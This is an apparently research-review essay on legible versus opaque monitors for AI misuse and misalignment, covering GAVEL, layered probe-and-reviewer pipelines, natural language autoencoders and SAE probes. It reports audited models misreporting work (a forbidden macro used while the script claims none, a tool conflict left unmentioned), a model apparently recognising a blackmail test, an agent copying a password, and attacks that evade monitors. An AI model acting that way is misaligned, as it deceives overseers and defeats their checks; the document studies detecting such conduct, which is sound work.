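Organisations often let an opaque model make decisions and then build a second, simpler model to explain them. Rudin objects that the simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, the organisation could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and someone reading a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

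A second model can also reproduce the decisions by different means. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks the finding doesn't support the accusation. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. The company keeps its formula secret, so outsiders could not read it to check whether COMPAS depends on race.

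Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "flute", and they look almost the same. Similarly, a monitor that highlights a suspicious passage shows the reviewer where to look but not what the monitor detected there.

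Rudin also argues that opaque models hide errors. One neural network for reading chest x-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and referred to the type of x-ray machine, not the patient. Rudin says that either an interpretable model or an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this shortcut, so the example rather weakens the case against such explanations. The COMPAS score is a stronger example. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the score is unlikely to notice.

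Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. The CORELS algorithm searched for short lists of rules that predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list it found predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, Rudin's team found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved predictions considerably.

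Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform. Both rules would permit an opaque monitor that catches more harm than a readable one, so their effect depends on how often a readable model can match an opaque one.

### The Rashomon set

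Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect that it often can. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

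Here F is the collection of models being considered, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error allowed. If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give a geometric argument for this in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, meaning that the two make nearly the same predictions. A ball of radius δ around any complicated model then contains a simple model. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of this size that fit inside it.

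They illustrate this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, which had invited researchers to build opaque models of loan default and then explain them. Seven kinds of model, using 23 facts about each borrower, were right between 69.7% and 73.8% of the time. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%. A decision tree that has only seven possible outcomes and fits in a small diagram scored about 72%.

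Rudin and colleagues think chance explains much of this. Two borrowers with identical records can have different luck, and a complicated model tends to learn accidents of the training data that won't recur. They say the argument fails if the labels follow from a complicated function with no randomness, because there may then be very few good models and no simple one among them. They also allow exceptions to their preference for readable models, such as when there is no practical way to build one.

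### Inputs without names

Activation monitors may be one of these exceptions. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data with meaningful features, and Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound waves. Activations are more like pixels than like a borrower's debts. A rule such as "raise an alarm if number 1,207 is above 0.8 and number 88 is below −0.3" is as short as anything CORELS produces, but nobody could say whether it is sensible. The Rashomon argument is a reason to expect a simple rule, but people can understand a rule about a table because the column headings tell them what each number measures.

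The argument from chance is weaker here too. Whether a borrower defaults depends on future events, but whether a message asks for malware depends mostly on the message itself. People disagree about borderline security questions, so the labels contain some noise, but many are closer to the complicated, nearly deterministic kind. Rudin and colleagues say a Rashomon set can also be large when the two classes are far apart, as with images of handwritten digits. Linear probes do very well on familiar data, so harmful and harmless activations may sometimes be that far apart. But the probes do much worse on data from new sources, which suggests that this separation isn't reliable.

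*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that if many kinds of algorithm perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. The best Gemini probes were nearly tied, but all of them were opaque, and the plain linear probe did far worse on long prompts. A tie between neural networks is even weaker evidence for a readable alternative when they differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such differences typically produce distinct networks with nearly identical performance, but those networks could all be equally hard to read.

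Part of the argument does carry over. Monitors that perform equally well on the training data can behave differently on new data, and someone who can read their rules can reject the ones that rely on a shortcut, provided the inputs have names.

A developer could build named concepts into the language model itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, whose predictions pass through a layer with directions for those concepts. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concepts stayed roughly constant as the models grew.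 The result is impressive, but part of each prediction still passes through channels with no names. An operator who already has a model would also have to replace it to use this method, or else have someone attach names from outside.

### GAVEL's phishing rule

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach. It defines 23 small, named "cognitive elements" that security staff can combine into rules. Each element describes something the model is doing or writing about, such as making a threat, telling the user to click on something, building trust, or discussing taxes.

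To teach a detector these elements, they used 300 short examples of each, written by GPT-4.1. They gave each example to the model they wanted to monitor, told it to think about the element while revising the text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This worked better than having the model only read the examples. For every token, they joined the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, across a block of middle and later layers. They then trained a small recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order, five at a time, to output a separate probability for each element.

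People write the rules on top of this detector. The formula for phishing is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for an email, supposedly from a bank, that tells customers to follow a link or lose their accounts. As the model writes it, the detector might produce these numbers, which are invented for illustration:

| Element | Highest probability so far | Threshold | Present? |
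|---|---|---|---|
| Create content | 0.94 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Click or enter | 0.88 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Provide or give | 0.31 | 0.50 | No |
| Personal information | 0.12 | 0.50 | No |

The rule fires because "Create content" and one of the three alternatives are both present. The operator can have GAVEL stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations. A reviewer sees which elements triggered the rule and on which tokens.

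Anyone who reads this rule can predict some of its mistakes. A charity newsletter that asks readers to click to register for an event also contains created content and an instruction to click. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' experiments, an element that appeared once usually counted as present for the rest of the conversation, so a report in the first turn and an unrelated link in the twelfth could together trigger the rule.

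Reading the phishing rule also reveals an error in the paper, which states the rule in two forms that don't match. The version in words includes an instruction to grant access, but the version in symbols has a different element in its place, an instruction to provide something. A careful reader can find this mismatch in a few minutes, whereas nobody would find one wrong weight among a linear probe's 3,584 by looking at them.

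### How well GAVEL detects misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racism, election propaganda, and three kinds of scam. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, each with 7 to 18 exchanges, and GPT-5 checked them. Each category had 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, included questions about the history of ethnic groups. The researchers reserved 50 of the harmful conversations in each category for setting thresholds.

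The closest opaque competitor was a classifier trained to recognise the nine categories directly from activations. In the table, both systems monitor the open model Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through.

| Measure | GAVEL | Opaque classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.92 |
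| Related harmless conversations flagged | Under 1% | 7% |
| Ordinary chats flagged (UltraChat dataset) | 8.8% | 3% |
| Everyday dialogues flagged (DialogSum dataset) | 0.8% | 0% |

GAVEL did better on harmless conversations designed to look suspicious but worse on ordinary ones, which matter more to most operators. A false positive rate of 8.8% means 88,000 false alarms in a million harmless chats, too many for a monitor that blocks replies. Some of GAVEL's rules may be too broad. The election rule fires whenever the model creates content and mentions electoral politics, so it would fire on a neutral summary of election results.

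The comparison also favors GAVEL because the opaque classifier learned from 9,000 malicious dialogues and no harmless ones. Developers normally train probes on both, and a probe trained that way would have been harder to beat, although GAVEL's detector didn't learn from ordinary harmless conversations either. Some of the error rates differ between the paper's tables. For online shopping scams, GAVEL's false positive rate is 0% in one table, 4% in another and 14% in a third, perhaps because the detectors or thresholds differed.

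Rozenfeld and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the text of the same conversations, using the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. GPT-4 and GAVEL each caught about 94% of the misuse, averaged over the nine categories. When attackers padded the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4's average fell to 23% while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. But these attackers were trying to fool a monitor that reads text and did not try to keep GAVEL's elements from activating.

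### Editing, sharing and auditing rules

The main advantage that Rozenfeld and colleagues claim is that operators can change a rule without retraining anything. If the phishing rule keeps flagging newsletters, an operator can add a condition, and the change takes effect at once. With an ordinary probe, the operator would have to collect examples of newsletters, retrain the probe and hope that nothing else changed.

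This works only as long as the existing elements are sufficient. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested whether GAVEL could catch a model that covertly promotes a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. Their rule requires the topic of healthcare, plus either deception or promotion, plus either building trust or playing a role. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4 caught 24%. But of the rule's five elements, only building trust was among the original 23, so the other four needed new examples and training. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to automate most of this work. With elements and rules that the tool generated, GAVEL caught between 76% and 98% of the harmful examples from three public datasets, though those figures don't account for false alarms.

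The GAVEL team hopes that organisations will share rules, as security teams already do with tools such as Snort and YARA. The examples and rules are plain text, so an operator can use them with any model after training a detector on that model's activations. The team did this with four models from different developers. Although all the training examples were in English, GAVEL still caught 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish, the same as in English, and 86% in Mandarin.

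A rule gives auditors a policy they can inspect and dispute. They can ask why the election rule has no condition about persuasion, and the operator has to answer. Some rules are harder to inspect. The romance scam rule uses 11 of the 23 elements, and working out which conversations would satisfy it takes some patience.

### The opacity moves down a level

An obvious objection is that only part of the monitor can be read. A person can read the rule "create content AND click", but not how GAVEL decides that "click" is present. The element detector takes up about 150 megabytes of memory, enough for nearly 40 million weights, and none of the weights has a name. Rules over SAE features have a milder form of the same problem, because each feature is a weighted sum of unnamed activations.

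This also weakens the comparison with security tools. A YARA rule can specify an exact sequence of bytes, so two companies that run it on the same file get the same result. If two companies share a GAVEL rule but train their own detectors, "making a threat" may mean something slightly different at each.

Researchers faced a version of this problem in medical imaging. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict named concepts, such as bone spurs, from an x-ray and then use only those concepts to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. But a concept's score can also contain information about other things, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model recommends cancer treatments using concepts such as tumour grade. If the score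 for tumour grade contains other information, a doctor who corrects the score will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

GAVEL avoids the most direct cause of leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes networks that learn the concepts and the final prediction together from those that learn them separately. Joint training can reward a concept's score for carrying any information that improves the final prediction. GAVEL's detector learns the elements separately from the final prediction, people write the rules, and each rule receives only a yes or no for each element. Misuse conversations help set the thresholds but don't train the detector.

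This strictness may reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that when a list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice, a model often needs some leakage to be accurate. Twenty-three elements certainly don't cover everything that makes a conversation dangerous, and a strict rule can't use what they leave out.

Separate training also doesn't ensure that a detector detects what its name says. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions in activation space that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by comparing average activations on prompts that announce a test with those on ordinary prompts. Noël kept the tasks fixed and changed only the wording around them. Two directions built with the same wording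 but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular), while directions built with different wordings averaged 0.37, though all of them would have had the same label. GAVEL's detector is more complicated, but its training also depends on one particular way of prompting the model to think about an element.

GAVEL's results hint that a monitor's readable rule may not match what the monitor detects. When GPT-4 judged conversations using the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, it flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. It flagged none without the definitions, and GAVEL flagged 1%. GPT-4 may have applied the definitions incorrectly. But if it applied them as written, GAVEL's low false positive rate would mean that its detectors respond to something narrower than "create content" and "electoral politics". The monitor would then be more accurate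 than its rule applied as written, and anyone who read the rule would misunderstand what the monitor detects.

### Testing the elements one at a time

The best reply to the objection is that GAVEL replaces one hard question with several easier ones. People argue about whether a message is phishing, but they can usually agree on whether it tells someone to click a link. Developers can therefore collect reliable labels for each element, measure how often its detector is wrong, and reuse that detector in many rules. After a false alarm, a reviewer can see whether the detector reported a link that wasn't there or the rule flagged a harmless one, and so which of the two needs fixing.

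Rudin accepts designs of this kind for images. One network Rudin recommends identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. A person can follow the comparisons and the sum, although the measure of similarity is itself learned. Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum, from models that people understand completely to models with only a few constraints. GAVEL belongs somewhere in the middle.

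The reply works only if developers test the elements on realistic conversations. Small errors add up, so a rule that needs three elements will miss 14% of the cases it describes if the detector finds each element 95% of the time, independently of the others. Good results for a whole rule don't show that each element detects what its label describes, as the election example suggests. To test an element for threats, developers would need conversations that contain the typical wording of a threat without any threat, and threats worded in ways that GPT-4.1 would not have generated.

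All this is feasible for phishing and scams. Deception is harder because it doesn't break down as easily into parts that people can label. The rule for covert medical marketing, for example, includes an element called "being deceptive". To test that element properly, developers would need realistic examples of deceptive models, which they also lack for testing an opaque monitor.

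## The case for an opaque detector with a legible explainer

Developers who want to catch deception lack realistic examples whether they choose an opaque monitor or a readable one. One option is to use separate systems for detection and explanation. An opaque detector, chosen for its accuracy and low compute use, flags exchanges for review, and a second system examines only those and describes them in terms a person can read. On this view, legibility matters most when someone has to decide what an alarm means and what to do about it, so the detector can be useful without explaining its alarms.

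Pairing an opaque detector with a legible explainer resembles the arrangement Rudin objected to, but Rudin mainly criticized using a second model that imitates the first one's decisions. The explainer here examines the flagged exchange itself, and it can be useful even when it shows that the alarm was false.

Sending alarms to a second stage also lets the operator flag more exchanges. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and lowering its threshold would raise these figures to 98% and 5%. At the lower threshold, a million harmless exchanges would produce about 50,000 false alarms, far too many if each one blocked a reply. If each one only triggers a closer look, the operator has to run about 50,000 extra checks, but the probe misses 2 in every 100 harmful exchanges instead of 10.

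Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade based on the same reasoning as the Gemini one. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can use a weaker model that needs less compute. The cascade was about as robust as a single classifier that judged every exchange, with 5.4 times less computational overhead. Adding linear probes to the text classifiers improved performance further.

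### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a longer chain that the company uses on its own internal traffic. The chain is meant to detect misaligned models and agents that act without authorisation, early enough for people to intervene. Activation probes are Layer 0, a language model that reviews the work is Layer 1, an investigative agent is Layer 2, and a wider automated investigation is Layer 3. People respond after that.

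A hypothetical case shows why an operator might want so many stages. An agent asked to repair a failing test copies a password out of a configuration file, and a probe fires. The reviewer reads the transcript and notes that the task didn't require a password. An investigating agent could then search the logs to find out whether the first agent used the password, and a wider investigation could look for other agents that had done the same. The person deciding whether to suspend the agent would then have a list of actions to look at and would hardly need the probe's score.

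The reviewer and the investigator are language models, so nobody can follow how they reach their conclusions either. But they can cite evidence for those conclusions, while a probe gives only a score, such as 0.93. If a report claims that the agent copied a password at a certain step, a person can open the transcript and check.

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat it. OpenAI also monitors its customers' use of GPT-6 Astra. That model's safety documentation describes a parallel system that covers all use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", so a chain of this kind may still need a lot of compute overall. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several protections, alongside alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block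 actions.

### Estimating what the probes miss

If the later layers examined only what the probes flag, OpenAI would learn nothing from them about what the probes miss. An operator can fill this gap by also sending the reviewer a random sample, say 5%, of the activity the probes did not flag. The sample catches a few missed cases, but it is more useful for estimating how many there are.

Suppose each unflagged case has the same probability p of entering the sample, and the reviewer finds k harmful cases there. The estimated number of missed cases is

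M = k / p

In a 5% sample of the unflagged traffic, each harmful case represents 20 in that traffic, so the estimated number of missed cases, M, is 20 times the number found. If the probes caught C harmful cases, their estimated miss rate is M/(C + M). For example, if the probes caught 9,000 and the sample contained 50, M would be 1,000 and the estimated miss rate would be 10%. The number in the sample varies by chance, so the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 7.5% to 12.4%.

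The estimate is much worse when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the monitor missed 10 of the 100 harmful ones. A 5% sample would contain none of those 10 about 60% of the time. Even with 58 missed cases, the sample would contain none about one time in twenty, so a sample without missed cases is weak evidence that the probes catch every harmful exchange. An operator would have to combine results over many months, during which the model, the probes and the traffic might all change.

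False alarms from the reviewer cause a larger distortion. The sample in this example has about 50,000 harmless exchanges. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would add 50 false discoveries, which become 1,000 missed cases when multiplied by 20. The real number was 10. Somebody therefore has to confirm the discoveries before using them in the estimate, and the later layers are well placed to do so. Harmful cases that the reviewer misses are harder to correct for. If the reviewer detects only half of the harmful cases, the estimate will be half as large as it should be, and it will leave out any kind of harm the reviewer never detects.

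A 5% sample would also take up most of the reviewer's time, because reviewing 50,000 sampled exchanges would take about 46 times as much work as reviewing the roughly 1,090 alarms the probe raised in the example. An operator can use that time better by sampling unevenly, for instance by taking half of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold and 1% of the rest. Each missed attack the reviewer finds then counts as one divided by its probability of selection, so 2 for the first group and 100 for the second. This gives a more precise estimate than even sampling if most missed attacks scored just below the threshold. It could give a less precise one if the probe scores some attacks very low, as it might with an attack designed to evade it.

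OpenAI has a further reason to want such estimates. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. If a new model sets off fewer alarms, it may be behaving better, or the probes may be catching less of its bad behaviour. Reviewing a random sample can help researchers tell which, as long as the reviewer can recognise the behaviour.

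### When the transcript shows too little

A reviewer that reads only text may undo some of what the probes achieve. One hope for activation monitors is that they will detect things a model doesn't write down. If a probe correctly flags such a case but the reviewer finds nothing suspicious in the transcript, the reviewer will probably treat the alarm as false. The reviewer is therefore most likely to dismiss the alarms in the cases where the probe adds the most.

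Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to expect more of these cases. In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to activations partly because models are increasingly able to work without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This argument is usually made for using activations to detect bad behaviour, but it applies equally to explaining that behaviour. If the transcript no longer shows why a model did something, a reviewer needs other evidence of the reason, and a verbalizer might provide it.

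### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built the most developed verbalizer, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Training any verbalizer is difficult because, as Anthropic explains, researchers don't know what an activation encodes, so they can't directly check a description of it. Instead, they check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone, which should be impossible if the description leaves out most of what the activation contains.

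The researchers take an activation vector h from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model under study. The verbalizer, a copy of that model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains one special token. The researchers replace that token's usual vector with a rescaled copy of h, and the verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.

The second model, called the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads the paragraphs without seeing h or the original text. A learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess, ĥ. The training objective is to make the average squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

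L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is straightforward to train because each description comes with the vector it should produce. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs discrete words, and the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. For the open models they studied, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

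Starting from plain copies didn't work because the verbalizer had never been trained on an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. The verbalizer kept the summaries' style, short paragraphs with headings, throughout its later training.

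To measure success, they used the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. That is impressive for a few paragraphs of prose, but it leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which could include what a safety reviewer needs.

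The objective does not require the description to make sense to a person, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. They then looked for such a code by rewording descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

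Unlike SAEs, NLAs aren't limited to a fixed list of features, and nobody has to work out afterwards what a feature means. But they take far more computation. If each description is 200 tokens long, describing 50 positions in a conversation means generating 10,000 tokens, about 20 times as many as in a 500-token reply. That would be practical for flagged exchanges but hardly for all traffic, which favours running a lightweight detector on everything and using an NLA to explain only what it flags.

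### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used NLAs to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers could not tell why from the transcripts. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

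In a case closer to what a deception monitor might flag, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. A reviewer who saw only the transcript might suspect it of hiding the tool's output. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much particular features contribute to an output, and these also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's.

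The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The timing supports that conclusion, but a model that notices a discrepancy and leaves it out has still failed to report accurately. The explanation would help a reviewer understand the failure, but the reviewer would still have to decide how serious it was.

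During the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. Anyone who read the script carefully could have caught the false statement. The NLA's descriptions added a likely motive because they referred to misleading whoever would grade the work, and nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

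Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without writing that it had. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It declined, and its written reasoning never raised the possibility of a test. But one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is accurate, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

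Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had another model grade the descriptions at those tokens, and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time. Transcripts from evaluations were flagged more often than transcripts from real use, and making the scenarios more realistic lowered the rate. Only two of 50 transcripts from ordinary internal coding work were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

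In these last two false alarms, the descriptions were probably right that the activations concerned evaluations, but the model was helping to build evaluations, not taking one. A description of an activation can identify the subject correctly and still leave the reviewer to work out the model's relation to it.

In a more systematic test, AI agents had to find the root cause of a model's misalignment, which researchers had deliberately trained into it for an earlier study. Agents with an NLA found the cause more often than agents with the comparison tools, and they could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. This is better evidence than the case studies, which the developers of the method selected themselves. But the agents knew they were there to investigate and could examine the model at length, unlike a reviewer who has to clear thousands of alarms a day, most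 of them false.

In the Russian and arithmetic cases, other methods found the odd behaviour first. Researchers then used the NLA to identify a possible cause, which they confirmed by independent means. This supports using verbalizers as explainers, and also suggests that their explanations should be treated as hypotheses to test.

### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA describes whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what the reviewer wants to know. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions, so a reviewer could give it activations from a flagged exchange and ask whether the model expects anyone to check its work. *LatentQA*, an early version of the idea, presented it as an extension of the probe that gives open-ended answers in words instead of a number or a single token.

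To train such an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, which they can get by controlling the text that the activations came from. If the system prompt tells a model to act as a pirate, for example, the right answer to a question about its role is "a pirate", and the oracle has to find this in the activations without seeing the prompt. Later researchers found that oracles answered better if they had first learned to reconstruct the surrounding text.

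As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, researchers can train oracles only on facts they can establish independently, so an oracle has to generalise from those to everything else. This matters for safety because it is harder to establish whether a model has a hidden plan than whether a prompt mentions a pirate. The shortage of realistic examples of deception therefore limits the explainer too. NLAs avoid this problem during training because they need no labelled answers, but researchers still need known cases to find out how far to trust the descriptions.

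### What the explainer leaves unexplained

The explainer can't examine an exchange that never reaches it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed about 42% of the cyberattack requests that an attacker had disguised as stories. Even if a perfect explainer examined every alarm from that probe, the system would still miss the same 42%. Also sending the explainer a random 5% of the unflagged exchanges would reduce this to about 40%. An operator using this design therefore still needs good evidence that the detector works. Random sampling provides some of that evidence, but only after the system is in use.

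The explainer also describes the wrong thing if a reviewer wants to know why the probe fired. A linear probe's alarm depends on both its weights and the activation, but a verbalizer describes only the activation, so its description would be the same if the probe's weights were completely different. Suppose a phishing probe has learned to react to the layout of an email, and it fires on an honest payment reminder. The verbalizer might correctly report that the model is writing a polite reminder about an invoice. The reviewer would then correctly dismiss the alarm without learning that the probe relies on layout, and the probe would fire on the next reminder too.

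The confusion is worse when the exchange really is harmful. If the description mentions a plan to steal passwords, the reviewer will assume that the probe detected the plan. But the probe may have reacted to the layout again, in which case it will miss the same plan in a chat message.

An NLA does allow a partial check if the probe is linear and reads the same layer. The operator can run the probe on both the original activation and the rebuilt activation ĥ, rescaled to match the original. If the original scores +2 and the rebuilt one scores −1, the description has left out whatever set off the alarm. If both score about +2, the operator can delete one sentence of the description at a time, rebuild the activation, and see which deletion lowers the score most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly deleted claims to measure each one's contribution to the reconstruction, and found the results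 noisy for individual texts. The check would probably be more useful over a few hundred alarms than for one.

Defenders of this arrangement can reply that a reviewer rarely needs to know why the probe fired. A reviewer deciding whether to stop an agent needs to know what the agent is doing, and a description of the model, together with the transcript, is more useful for that than a description of the probe. This is a good reply for individual alarms, but it doesn't help the engineers who maintain the probe. They have to know which feature it relies on before they can predict where it will fail next.

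It also makes the whole system's accuracy depend on the explainer. Verbalizers sometimes invent details, and a reviewer could dismiss a correct alarm after reading a fluent description that makes the exchange sound harmless. If a probe catches 90 of 100 harmful exchanges and reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of those alarms after reading the explanations, the system stops 81. An operator who chose the opaque probe for its accuracy would have to test it together with the explainer and the reviewers to find out how much of that accuracy remains.

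## How much accuracy a legible monitor gives up

If a legible monitor caught as much harm as an opaque detector, operators would have little reason to pair the opaque detector with an explainer. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing a probe trained on raw activations with one trained on SAE features. A probe that uses hundreds of SAE features is too long to be legible, but the comparison shows how much accuracy a developer loses by switching to named inputs. Using a rule short enough to read can reduce accuracy further.

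### A benchmark of 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Most of the work used Gemma-2-9B, and the probes used only the last token's activations at layer 20. Each probe had up to 1,024 training examples.

They expected SAE probes to do best when the training data were poor, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts has fewer ways to go wrong. So they also trained probes on sets with as few as two examples, sets in which one class made up as little as 5% of the examples, and sets with up to half of the labels wrong.

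Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The practitioner starts with five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The researchers then added SAE probes to the list and checked whether the final test scores improved. This procedure avoids the common mistake of training dozens of SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score, which will produce some wins by luck.

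The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when data were plentiful and balanced, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. When labels are wrong, the validation data are unreliable too, so for that case the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage.

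These results show that SAE probes add little to the ordinary methods, but developers who want named inputs also need to know how much accuracy they would lose by using an SAE probe instead. On 24 of the same tasks, Spanioli and David report an average accuracy of 81.66% for the SAE probe and 83.76% for logistic regression on raw activations, a fairly small loss of about two percentage points.

The SAE probes had more trouble when the test data differed from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight such tasks, and logistic regression on raw activations generally held up better. In one task, the probe had to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase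 at all. The feature's description was about mentions of living rooms, so anyone who had read it would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

The researchers also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on shortcuts. They took the eight strongest features for a task, had a language model rank them by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by altering the data, so most of that loss seems to come from the relevant features themselves.

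### Harmful requests in new disguises

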